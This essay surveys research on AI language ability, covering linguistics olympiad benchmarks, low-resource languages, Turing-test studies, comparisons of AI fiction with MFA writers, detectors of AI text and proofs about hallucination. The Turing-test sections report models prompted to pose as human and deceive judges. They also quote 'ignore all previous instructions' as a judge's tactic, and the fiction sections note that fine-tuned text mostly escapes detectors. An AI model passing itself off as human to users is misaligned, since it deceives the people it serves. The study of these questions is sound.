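Until 2026, models did badly on such puzzles. The best model scored 38.7% on the harder problems in LingOly, a 2024 collection of UK olympiad problems. *Linguini* (2024) took 894 questions from past international contests, and the best model got 24.05% of them right. *Can LLMs Generate and Solve Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?* (2025) found that OpenAI's o1 solved 19 UK puzzles perfectly, but these were mostly easier ones in languages such as Italian and Japanese, which it probably knew already.

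In *LingOly-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this advantage by consistently swapping letters in 82 UK problems. The swaps had to preserve whatever the solution depended on. In Turkish, for example, the ending that means "without" is -siz after e or i, -suz after o or u, -süz after ö or ü, and -sız after a or ı. The swaps kept each pair of vowels together, so a solver could still find the pattern but would not recognise the words as Turkish.

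The best models' scores fell from about 59% to 48% when the problems were disguised with strange spelling. GPT-5 scored 48% overall on the disguised versions and less than 31% on the hardest ones. In an experiment with 172 people on six fairly easy problems, those who got disguised versions did 5.7% worse. The strange spelling itself may therefore account for part of the models' drop.

Giving models more attempts did not help much. Garnham and Shareghi, in *Could language models win the International Linguistics Olympiad?*, combined up to 32 attempts at each disguised problem, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still scored only 36.5% and DeepSeek R1 34.8%. After the 2025 olympiad, the blogger yongzx gave GPT-5 Pro 98 questions from the team contest (*Can GPT-5 Pro win the gold medal on International Linguistics Olympiad (IOL)?*, 2025). It got 8 right without web access and did much better with it, partly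 by finding the official solutions.

Some of the apparent improvement since then comes from differences in scoring. The earlier benchmarks gave no credit for partly correct answers or good explanations, while the IOL jury gives credit for both. But even when only exact answers counted, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 68.1% on the 2026 problems, which come from a harder contest than the UK ones.

Scores from a re-run of *Linguini* are not comparable with the original results, because the scoring seems to have changed. The original test counted each of the 894 questions separately. In the re-run, models apparently had to get every part of a problem right to score at all, since all the new scores are multiples of 1/160 and the benchmark has 160 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol got 33.8% and Claude Opus 4.8 got 26.9%, not far above the best score from 2024, but the stricter scoring may explain why the gain looks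 so small.

Longer reasoning is a likely cause of the real improvement. A solver has to guess a rule, check it against every example and revise it, which takes many steps. Khouja and colleagues found that o3-mini scored 13% on disguised problems when set to reason briefly and 31% when set to reason longer. The developers of the medal-level models have not disclosed enough about their training to confirm this explanation. Whatever the cause, the low scores through 2025 reflected a contingent weakness, since later models of the same general kind largely overcame it.

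### Solving a puzzle and using a language

An olympiad problem contains only a small part of a language, and its author usually leaves out exceptions. Neacşu, who writes such problems, describes one about verbs in Yimas. The standard grammar takes more than 35 pages to explain how these verbs show who did what to whom. The problem had fewer than 25 examples, so it left out "I" and "we" as subjects, along with the singular "you", and solving it would not enable someone to hold a conversation in Yimas.

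Without help, models can't use many such languages either. *Out of Parameters, Saved by Syntax* (2026) reports that even the best models cannot translate Kalamang, a language of New Guinea, or Owens Valley Paiute, though its evidence on Kalamang dates from 2024. According to the paper, enough text for models to learn these languages in training is unlikely ever to appear. *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (2025) points out that models that have seen enough of a low-resource language can often translate out of it reasonably well, so writing it is again the harder task.

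Sinanta, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026) measured how models' writing gets worse as text in a language gets scarcer in *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies*. They asked Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini to write in six Southeast Asian languages, and two native speakers of each language rated fluency from 1 to 5. When the prompt gave only a topic, five-word sentences averaged 4.99 in Indonesian, 3.96 in Javanese, 3.50 in Minangkabau and 3.07 in Acehnese. About 41% of the words in the Acehnese texts were not in the Acehnese dictionary.

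Adding language material to the prompt helped mainly where the models lacked data. Example sentences raised the Acehnese score to 3.64. In Minangkabau, examples together with 300 words from a dictionary raised the score from 3.50 to 4.32. The same kind of help lowered the score for Vietnamese paragraphs from 4.72 to 3.54, probably because the models already wrote good Vietnamese and the word lists pushed them towards odd combinations.

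Training can also make models better at using such help. Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, gave a model with 4 billion weights dictionary entries, translated sentences and grammar passages, and rewarded it for translations that resembled the correct ones. On five languages that were not in this training, its average score for overlap with the correct translation, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.18 to 0.27. Training it to imitate correct translations instead lowered the score to 0.09, even though it gave better results on the languages in the training set. A score of 0.27 is still poor, but the improvement shows that a model can learn a general skill of using a dictionary and examples.

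A model that is good at language puzzles may still write unnatural everyday prose, even in languages with tens of millions of speakers. For *The Invisible Gap* (2026), native speakers rated 72 responses by several models in Hindi, Telugu and Kannada written in Latin letters. GPT-5.5 averaged 10.73 out of 12, and Claude Opus 4.8, the model with the gold-medal score, averaged 9.30, although an automatic measure had rated the two almost equally. Raters noticed unnatural words, the wrong level of formality and sentences built like English ones. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) found that AI judges sometimes ranked models' Bashkir in the opposite order to native speakers. Automatic scores can therefore make a model's command of a smaller language look better than it is.

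The remaining gap seems to come mostly from missing data. A model can't know a Kalamang word that is in neither its training text nor its prompt, and training it on more English won't supply the word. Missing text limits what the model can write in Kalamang, but it also limits a person who has never come across the language. A difference in principle between people and models would be more plausible if people learned to write much better from the same material. Sinanta and colleagues did not give people their word lists and examples, so it is unclear whether people would write better Acehnese from them.

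## Can people tell a model's conversation from a person's?

Unlike grammar tests and language puzzles, a conversation has no set questions or official answers, and either speaker can raise any subject. Partly for this reason, the mathematician Alan Turing chose conversation for a test of machines in 1950. In his imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a man and a woman, and the man tries to pass as the woman. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the usual modern version, a machine and a person both try to convince a judge that they are human, and the machine passes if judges do no better than guessing.

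Some experiments use a simpler two-party version, in which the judge talks to one partner and decides whether it is a machine. This is easier for the machine, because the judge can only compare it with an imagined person and doesn't know how many partners are machines. A judge who believes everyone is human will be fooled by every machine. In the three-party version, the judge knows that exactly one of the two players is a machine and can put the same question to both.

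### Five-minute and fifteen-minute chats

For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from a website that pays research participants. Judges saw the two chats side by side for up to five minutes. The 1,023 games had a median length of eight messages.

The machines included OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B, each with and without instructions to adopt a persona. For comparison, the researchers added OpenAI's older GPT-4o, without a persona, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules for matching keywords. Judges chose the machine as the human in the following shares of games:

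| Machine | Undergraduates | Online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMA with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMA without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) objects that a machine should never score above 50% on such a test, because judges would pick GPT-4.5 half the time if it wrote exactly as people do. On this view, its score of 73% means that judges noticed a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem, so one of any two people might win most games. The model apparently fitted the judges' idea of a person better than the real participants did. This is different from writing like an average person,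 but we would not expect it if machine conversation were recognisably worse than human conversation.

The LLaMA result is less certain. Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if its score is not significantly below 50%, and a small sample makes it easier to pass. The 45% among undergraduates comes from 108 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 55%.

The researchers then ran 396 fifteen-minute games with 205 new online participants, bringing the total to nearly 500 people, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. The median conversation had 22 messages. The researchers used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. When the models were given the persona, judges chose GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games and LLaMA in 56%, compared with 17% for ELIZA. Online judges had chosen LLaMA in 65% of the shorter games. The extra time may have helped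 judges a little, but a difference of this size could also be chance.

### What the persona prompt does

Even in the basic prompt, which had no persona, the researchers told the models that they were in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that they were human. The prompt also included the human players' instructions and some recent news. The persona prompt added an instruction to write like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers had chosen this prompt after trying five prompts on seven models.

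Models may score lower without the persona prompt because they can imitate a person but do so only when asked. The prompt describes how to write but does not supply replies, so the model still has to answer unexpected questions in character. Jones and Bergen add that developers could train a model to behave this way without a prompt.

Another explanation is that the test rewards a style that people wrote into the prompt. Judges mentioned linguistic style more often than any other kind of reason, in 27% of cases. The human players had no instructions to act like a slangy teenager, and might have scored better with them. ELIZA did about as well as GPT-4o, which also suggests that judges were not simply choosing the better conversationalist. Some judges chose ELIZA because they didn't expect an AI to be so rude or sarcastic.

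A Finnish experiment helps separate these explanations. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, described their Turing test to ChatGPT 5.2 and asked it for a prompt for the machine player. The suggested prompt called for incomplete sentences, everyday expressions and occasional forgetfulness, and advised against lists and constant friendly validation. The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer. In games played in Finnish, 17 of 36 judges identified the human, 16 mistook the model for the human and 3 were undecided.

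At least one newer model could work out for itself what would look human when asked. The researchers had expected judges to do better than chance in Finnish, because models have seen much less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written standard. But the sample is small, and the result doesn't rule out judges being right up to about two-thirds of the time. Both explanations seem partly right, since style sways many judges and models can produce that style on request. The low scores without a persona don't show a principled limit, because a change of prompt removes them.

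### What judges asked and what worked

Most judges in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games chatted with the other player rather than setting difficult problems. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They asked directly whether the other player was human in 19%, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

The most successful judges typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried commands like "ignore all previous instructions", which people use to make a chatbot abandon its role. Few judges did this, and those who did may have been more skilled anyway. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen suggest that models imitate answers about experiences easily because people have written so much about falling in love or feeling the wind on their face. A player's lack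 of knowledge was one of the better reasons for judging it human. Judges can recognize a model that answers everything, so to pass as a person it has to leave unanswered some questions it could answer.

The Finnish judges explained their choice after every question, which shows more directly where they went wrong. In 23 cases they took colloquial language as a sign of a human. They were right in two of these, wrong in 15 and undecided in six. In the researchers' example, a judge asked what advice the players would give their ten-year-old selves. One said not to worry so much about what others think, and the other recommended exercise and buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge chose the first as the human because of a missing comma and a colloquial verb form.

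In earlier imitation games, people pretended to belong to a group they were not part of, and language was the most reliable clue because outsiders make mistakes with local expressions. The Finnish judges apparently assumed that a machine would make such mistakes too. They did better when they relied on what they knew about language models' weaknesses, though there were only 24 such cases.

### Whether the text gives the machine away

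A machine can pass as a person because its text contains no sign of where it came from, or because judges miss the signs. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) separated these possibilities in a study with over 3,800 human judges. The judges read short stories about things like irony and deception, each followed by one answer from a person and one from a model, and had to tell the answers apart. The researchers also trained a simple statistical classifier on features such as the answers' length, typing errors and punctuation.

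The classifier separated human answers from GPT-4's with 98% accuracy and from GPT-5's with 92.5%. People found GPT-5 much harder to detect than GPT-4. On a scale where zero means guessing, their sensitivity fell from 1.36 for GPT-4 to 0.77 for GPT-5 when they had to find the AI's answer, and from 1.10 to 0.27 when they had to find the human's. When GPT-5 was the judge, it scored about 2 on both tasks. The text therefore still contained signs of whether a person or a model wrote it, but people made little use of them.

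Other researchers have had people (a displaced test) or models (an inverted test) judge transcripts of Turing tests. In *Judging the Judges*, Rathi, Bergen and Jones gave 50 students transcripts of two-party chats. The students were right 60% of the time, compared with 64% for the judges who had held the conversations, a difference that could be chance. Being able to ask questions did not help much, perhaps because the original judges had rarely asked revealing ones. GPT-4o was right 49% of the time on the same task, no better than guessing, because it took most of the players for human. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people who read group discussions picked out the real ones 61% of the time.

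Newer models are better judges. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. Claude Opus 4.6 identified the human 78% of the time and GPT-5.5 76%, compared with 55% for the original judges. But the persona made machines harder for these models to identify too. Claude's accuracy fell from 96% against machines without a persona to 59% against those with one. GPTZero, a commercial program for detecting AI text, scored 89% overall and was not affected by the persona. It relies on statistical patterns typical of language models, and it did badly on ELIZA, which both Claude and GPT-5.5 recognised every time.

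These results rule out the strongest interpretation of a pass, that the model's text is statistically the same as a person's. They don't show that the model is worse at conversation, because differences in punctuation and typing errors reflect habit, and software can often tell two human writers apart by such habits too.

### A test of lying or of language

A more basic objection is that the Turing test measures deception. The human player only has to be honest, while the machine has to invent a life and deny what it is. Jones has called the test "a game about lying for the models". A model that admits to being an AI fails at once, however well it converses, so failing is weak evidence of a limit on what it can do with language. Passing is better evidence of linguistic ability, because the model has to reply fittingly to whatever the judge says while keeping up a false identity.

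Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of correctly telling the machine from the person after five minutes. He also predicted that "the use of words and general educated opinion" would change so much that people could speak of thinking machines without expecting an argument. *Large Language Models and the Turing Test* (Rapaport, 2025) treats the second prediction as central. On this reading, the important question is whether people come to treat machines as intelligent. Many ordinary users already do, but many experts do not.

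This is a reasonable account of what Turing hoped to show, but it concerns what people call thinking. Whether people can tell a machine's messages from a person's is a separate question, which experiments can answer whether or not people say the machine thinks. Rapaport's distinction between credulous and expert judges still matters here, because almost all the judges in these experiments were ordinary people with no training.

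For such judges, the results are evidence against any principled limit that would make a model's side of a short written chat recognisably worse than a person's. Current models appear to meet the standard of Descartes' conversation test for at least fifteen minutes.

### More time and better judges

The strongest contrary result comes from *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025), which set no time limit. In it, 36 of 37 judges correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo. When the researchers ran Turing's original game, in which a man imitates a woman, only 16 of 37 judges were right. The model clearly failed by Turing's standard, which compares how often judges are wrong in the two games. The researchers suggest that short time limits may explain why other models have passed.

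Their own data barely support this explanation. The games with the model lasted 14 minutes on average, about as long as Jones and Bergen's longer games, and judges who took more time were not significantly more accurate. The model and the prompt are more likely causes. GPT-4-Turbo is older than the models that passed, and it was prompted to use "formal language" and make frequent grammatical errors, which is an odd combination for a student in a casual chat.

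The Finnish games had no time limit either and lasted from 30 to 100 minutes. But judges asked only about five questions on average, and each was also answering another judge's questions. Jones and Bergen suggest that future studies test conversations of an hour or more, expert judges, rewards for accuracy, and practice with feedback. In their own experiments, people who said they knew a lot about language models were no more accurate than others, but self-reported knowledge is not the same as expertise.

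Judges with special knowledge of a subject may be harder to fool. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model used climbing slang and facts fluently but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. General questions about human experience barely helped Jones and Bergen's judges, so it may take someone who has had a particular experience to spot a false account of it. This was only one test, however, and newer models might do better.

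Speech gives people further clues. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people judged spoken dialogues correctly about 73% of the time, so a model that passes as human in typed chat may not do so in speech.

A judge may also know the person whom the machine is imitating. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built from ten years of private messages to imitate one of the researchers. When friends and colleagues chatted with both for up to ten minutes, 13 of 20 picked the real person. When the system competed with a friend also imitating the researcher, judges preferred the system in 7 of 10 games. Neither result differs significantly from chance, and the rules barred personal questions that would have settled the matter. The paper also describes another study based on a decade of private messages, in which the imitations did far better with strangers than with people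 who knew the person being imitated.

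## Can models write as well as skilled authors?

A model can pass as a person in a typed chat by making small talk and leaving out a comma, so passing is little evidence of how well it writes. Writing fiction takes more than minimal competence with language, since most people who use language well could not publish a short story. Many people also expect machines to reach a limit in fiction. The psychologist Deena Weisberg, quoted in The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026), says people assume that creative writing requires "emotional understanding and lived experience", and so underestimate what AI can do.

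Readers' opinions of a text depend partly on who they think wrote it, so a fair test of how well models write has to be blind. In Princeton CDH's *Everyone prefers human writers even AI* (2025), 556 people and a panel of language models judged which of two texts better captured a given style. The researchers sometimes swapped the labels saying which text was human, and the same text got different ratings under different labels. In research described in University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, Justin Berg and his colleagues found that readers enjoyed identical writing less if they believed AI was involved. Nothing they tried, including humanising the AI and presenting the text as a collaboration, reliably reduced this penalty. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes what seems to be the same research, with sixteen experiments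 and 27,491 participants.

### Trained writers against three models

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, ran a blind comparison between models and strong human writers. They recruited 28 writers, 27 of whom had or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual graduate degree for creative writers in the United States. Almost all had published fiction in literary magazines.

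The task was to write a passage of 200 to 450 words in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Margaret Atwood, Han Kang or Cormac McCarthy. The instructions contained twenty passages by the author, a description of the author's style, and a detailed summary of a real passage to recreate. The summary for Ottessa Moshfegh, for example, described a narrator who repeatedly watches footage of the September 11 attacks and sees a woman who resembles a lost friend leap from a tower. Three writers imitated each author. They could choose which author to imitate, had no time limit, and earned $75 per passage.

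OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, and each wrote one passage per author. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 of the authors, all living.

The 28 writers then judged pairs of human and AI passages, though never their own, and so did 131 college-educated readers from the United States and Britain. Nobody told them that any of the passages came from a machine. Three experts and five lay readers judged each pair, and the majority decided. To judge style, they also saw the author's original passage. The majority chose the AI passage in the following shares of pairs:

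| | Experts | Lay readers |
|---|---|---|
| Better writing, prompted models | 17% | 56% |
| Better writing, fine-tuned model | 62% | 69% |
| Closer to the author's style, prompted models | 28% | 47% |
| Closer to the author's style, fine-tuned model | 81% | 80% |

When models were only prompted, experts preferred the human writing in 82.7% of pairs. After fine-tuning, they preferred the AI writing in 56 of 90 pairs (62.2%), a small enough sample that the true figure could be anywhere from just over half to about 72%. The experts' preference on style was much clearer.

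According to the paper's abstract, lay readers "consistently preferred AI writing", but with prompted models they chose the human passage slightly more often on style. The 56% who preferred AI on quality could also be chance. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) is a larger study with the same design. Its 516 general readers clearly favoured the prompted models on quality and had no significant preference on style. Its 28 expert judges appear to be the same people as in the first study, so it does not independently confirm the experts' change of preference.

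### What fine-tuning changes

A model can read twenty passages by Moshfegh in its prompt, but they don't change its weights. It still has the habits it acquired in earlier training, including those of a helpful chatbot. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the author's style becomes the model's default.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon bought electronic copies of each author's books and cut them into passages of about 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o wrote a plain summary of each passage. The researchers then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to produce the original passage when given its summary and an instruction to write in the author's style. As in pretraining, each copy learned to predict the next word, but from many examples of how one author turned plain events into prose. Training took, on average, 583 times as many tokens as the prompts contained.

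This training excluded the passage that the model would later have to recreate. The AI passages shared only short sequences of words with the originals, even allowing for gaps, and none repeated distinctive phrases word for word. So the fine-tuned models probably didn't win by copying.

Fine-tuning also removed many of the signs that a machine had written the text. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that Pangram, a commercial detector of AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, experts were less likely to choose passages that Pangram scored as more likely to be machine-written. The density of clichés accounted for about 16% of this effect before fine-tuning and almost none afterward.

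This reversal is strong evidence against a fixed limit on how well models can write passages of this length and kind. The fine-tuned model had the same architecture as the prompted GPT-4o, and its additional training still consisted of predicting text. If that architecture or kind of training prevented a model from writing literary prose that experts prefer, fine-tuning could not have helped. The result also doesn't depend on a few easily imitated authors. The fine-tuned models won more than half of the quality comparisons for 28 of the 30 authors, and for 24 of them readers chose the AI more often after fine-tuning than before. The amount an author had published made little difference.

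The human writers had a disadvantage because they received only twenty passages, while the model trained on all of the author's books. The writers may have read more of the author's work, but probably not all of it. The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether people or models learn a style more efficiently. The unequal access does not weaken the case against a limit on how well models can write, because that case depends only on what the model produced.

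The experiment also doesn't show that a model can match Atwood or McCarthy. The researchers left the original authors out of the contest because judges might recognise their passages. The human competitors were talented early-career writers imitating someone else. The models also didn't have to think of a story, because the summary gave them the characters and events.

### What readers reward

Experts and lay readers gave different reasons for their choices. Lay readers often praised a passage for flowing well or being easy to follow. One complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were "unbearably long", although Wallace is known for long sentences. Experts wrote longer explanations and more often discussed the narrator's point of view, the imagery and the rhythm. One praised the fine-tuned imitation of Marilynne Robinson for repeating a sentence pattern, as in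 "The wind was dying, the sun was sinking".

Experts also agreed with each other much more than lay readers did. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that experts scored between 0.41 and 0.67, and lay readers between 0.07 and 0.22. Individual lay preferences were therefore close to arbitrary, though they favoured AI on average. The experts' standards weren't entirely stable either. When the researchers later told 21 of them which passages were written by a machine, one worried about having judged mainly by readability and chosen the easier passage over the more unusual one.

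The best-known study of ordinary readers is *Bot or not*, by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University, published in *Judgment and Decision Making* in 2026. Its first experiment had 1,682 participants. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, each participant read one of six short stories, three written by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. The researchers told participants whether a person or an AI had written the story, but this was sometimes false.

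Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports that readers rated AI stories 6% higher on quality and 8% higher on how engaging they were than human-written ones. Believing that a person had written a story raised its rating by a further 3%, so in this experiment the text affected ratings more than the label did. Participants gave the highest ratings to AI stories they thought a person had written.

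In two further experiments, 905 people read both kinds of story and guessed where each came from. They were right 39% of the time in one and 52% in the other, which the researchers describe as no better than chance. People who said they knew a lot about AI did better, but those who said the same about literature did not. These results are compatible with the MFA experiment, because the trained writers were choosing the better passage instead of guessing its source, and because rating your own expertise is different from having trained for years.

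Three human stories are too few to represent human fiction. If the researchers had picked three better ones, the AI's advantage might have disappeared, however many people took part. An informal test by the fantasy author Mark Lawrence also used too few stories, but its human stories were by award-winning authors. Visitors to his blog rated eight stories of about 350 words each. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that they could not reliably tell which stories were AI-written, and that they preferred the AI stories. Anyone could take part, so the voters may not be typical readers.

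### Detection and the Commonwealth Prize

The researchers in these experiments knew who had written each text, but publishers and prize juries usually have only the text and the author's word. Authors have lost publishing deals or had their books withdrawn from sale after being accused of using AI, according to Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026).

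One such dispute began after the Commonwealth Foundation announced the regional winners of its Short Story Prize on May 13, 2026. According to *The Latest AI Writing Controversy Is Different* (2026), a summary of an article by Vauhini Vara in The Atlantic, online readers pointed to strained metaphors and formulaic rhythms in one winning story, published by the magazine *Granta*. Detection software classified the story as AI-generated, and similar suspicions then fell on two other winners.

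This evidence does not establish that a machine wrote any of the stories. People wrote strained metaphors long before language models existed, so they are weak evidence. The software is better evidence, but readers can easily overestimate what a positive result means. *The literary world is sleepwalking into an AI disaster*, an opinion piece in The Argument that sides with the accusers, relies on Pangram and cites a 2025 study by University of Chicago economists, who found that Pangram wrongly flagged at most 0.5% of human texts.

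The probability that a flagged author is innocent depends on both that figure and how many of the texts came from machines. Suppose a prize receives 1,000 stories, 10 of them machine-written, and the detector catches 97% of those. It will flag about 10 machine-written stories and about 5 human ones, so about a third of the flagged authors will be innocent. If 200 of the stories were machine-written, it would flag about 194 of them and 4 human ones, and only 2% of the flagged authors would be innocent. A jury that doesn't know how many entrants used AI therefore can't tell how likely a flagged author is to be innocent.

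Error rates may also vary with the kind of writing. Pangram misclassified no human passages in the MFA experiment, but those writers all lived in the United States, while the Commonwealth winners came from several countries. Pangram also missed nearly all of the passages written by fine-tuned models, so a negative result does not guarantee human authorship.

The dispute is therefore hard to use as evidence about what models can write. Either a machine wrote at least one of the stories and won over a prize jury, or people wrote them all and readers and software mistook human prose for a machine's. The clues that readers and software found do not establish which happened.

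### Why machine stories resemble each other

Researchers have to compare many stories to tell whether a model keeps writing the same kind, because a blind comparison of two passages can't show this. A team from the University of Maryland and Google DeepMind analysed more than 50,000 AI-generated short stories, according to 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad*. The AI stories tended to over-explain their themes and follow a single tidy plot. Human stories had more morally ambiguous choices and moved around more in time. Models also differed from one another. For example, ChatGPT overused dream sequences, and Gemini described its characters too much. Even so, the AI stories were more alike in construction than the human stories were.

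The headline's "stupid and bad" goes further than these findings support. A story can be recognisable and still be good, and many readers like tidy plots and clear themes. Il Foglio quotes Cameron Jones, who ran Turing tests with Bergen, as saying that models learn to become "a sort of average, inoffensive and accommodating individual" who appeals to nearly everyone. This could explain both why lay readers liked AI stories in the blind tests and why someone who reads hundreds of them would get bored.

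Post-training is a likely cause of much of this sameness. Pretraining rewards a model for matching the probabilities of human text, including its variety. If one in ten human stories on some subject opened with a dream, a perfect base model would open with a dream one time in ten. Post-training on human preferences instead rewards whatever people rate highly. A common method looks for the highest average rating while penalising the model for moving away from its earlier probabilities. The ideal result for a response y is

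P_after(y) = P_before(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here r(y) is the rating, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller β shifts more probability towards highly rated outputs.

Suppose a base model has ten possible openings for a story, each with a probability of 10%, and raters score one of them one point higher than the rest. If β is 0.5, post-training raises the probability of that opening to 45%. If β is 0.25, the probability rises to 86%, and the other nine share the remaining 14%. Raters can't easily correct this amplification of a slight preference, because they usually compare a few responses to one prompt and don't see that the opening they like also appears in thousands of other stories.

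This narrowing results from training choices, since developers could use a larger β, reward variety, or choose raters with more unusual tastes. The fine-tuning results support this view on style, because additional training removed most of what made GPT-4o's prose recognizable as AI-written. They are weaker evidence about how varied a single model's writing can be, because each fine-tuned copy learned to imitate one author and could have been just as repetitive in its new style.

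They also leave open whether fine-tuning would fix the tidy plots. In the MFA experiment, every model worked from a summary of a famous author's passage, so none had to invent its own story. A better test would have a fine-tuned model invent stories and compare their structure with that of the author's stories. If the plots stayed just as tidy after many kinds of training, that would be some evidence of a deeper limit.

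The human baseline matters here as well. A single novelist also has favourite subjects and phrases, so a thousand stories by one model will look repetitive next to a thousand by different people, just as one novelist's would. A fairer test of ability would compare the model's stories with a thousand by one person, although few people have written that many. For readers and publishers, the comparison with many people is still the relevant one, because millions of users get their text from a few models. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite earlier research which found that relying on AI for creative writing makes the work less diverse as a whole.

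### Writing at book length

Someone who can write a good 450-word passage may still be unable to finish a novel. A novelist has to keep facts consistent, develop characters, and prepare for events hundreds of pages ahead. Chakrabarty and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a language model could not on its own balance coherence, quality, theme and plot over thousands of words, but that it was "merely a matter of time" before models could. Both statements are opinions, since their experiments tested only short passages. The models they used date from 2024.

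Nothing in the architecture obviously limits models at this length. A novel of 100,000 words takes up roughly 130,000 tokens, which some models can hold in a single prompt. A model may not make good use of an early chapter even when it has access to it, but it can also write an outline, keep notes on its characters, and revise its drafts, as a novelist does. One of the MFA writers contrasted AI's polished first attempts with the slower human process of "revision and going back". Comparing a model's single attempt with a novel that someone revised for years would underestimate what the model could do with the same chance to revise.

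Chakrabarty and colleagues report that companies such as Sudowrite help customers write whole books with AI, and that some AI-generated books have become popular on Amazon's Kindle store. People may still have planned the plots, chosen among drafts and corrected mistakes. The researchers put the typical cost of fine-tuning a model and generating a novel's worth of raw text at $81, but they did not count the human work needed to make that text publishable. The amount of human work still needed would be a good measure of the remaining gap between models and skilled authors.

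Sales provide some indirect evidence. Holloway, in *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings*, mentions a study by Chakrabarty of more than 14,000 self-published titles, which found that books with signs of AI generation sold less than human-written ones. The AI books may have been worse, but sales also depend on marketing and on an author's existing readers. People who leave telltale signs of AI in the text may also put less effort into the rest of the book. And if detectors miss most text from fine-tuned models, the study may have counted some of the better AI books as human-written.

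## Must a language model state falsehoods?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations, and some have tried to prove that language models cannot avoid them. If these researchers are right, there is a principled limit on how well a language model can inform people.

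### Questions built to defeat a model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue from the theory of computation. They treat a model as a computable function, a program that takes any text and always finishes with an answer. Another function, the ground truth, gives the one correct answer to each question. They define a model as hallucinating if it still gets at least one question wrong however long it trains.

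The proof uses Georg Cantor's diagonal method, which he invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. List all the models and all the possible questions, and fill in each model's answers. Each stage of a model's training counts as a separate model. The table might begin like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
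| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Ground truth | no | yes | no |

Changing each answer on the diagonal gives the ground truth, so model 1 is wrong about question 1, model 2 about question 2, and so on. The ground truth is computable, because a program can find the answer to question 500 by running model 500 on it and changing the result. The list can include every program whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, which, according to Xu and colleagues, covers all existing models.

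The list can also contain just one model at different stages of training. So for any system whose answers are computable, there is some ground truth that it gets wrong. This includes search engines, databases, and any person whose answers a computer could in principle simulate.

The conclusion depends on the assumption that the ground truth could be any computable function, including one built to contradict the model. If the subject is fixed, the conclusion no longer follows. For example, a table of the world's capitals answers every question about capitals correctly. Xu and colleagues argue that their formal world is part of the real one, so real models must hallucinate too, but the proof does not show that anybody would ask the constructed questions. One everyday question that does work this way is "Will your answer to this question be 'no'?", which any person or machine that has to answer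 yes or no will get wrong.

Xu and colleagues also prove that a model can make infinitely many errors. They define the correct answer to each question so that it differs from the answers of all the models listed so far, which makes model 500 wrong about every question from the 500th onward. But infinitely many errors can still be rare in practice. However people choose their questions, they will almost always choose from some finite part of the list, and a model's errors might all lie beyond that part. Suzuki and colleagues reach this conclusion in their reply, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025).

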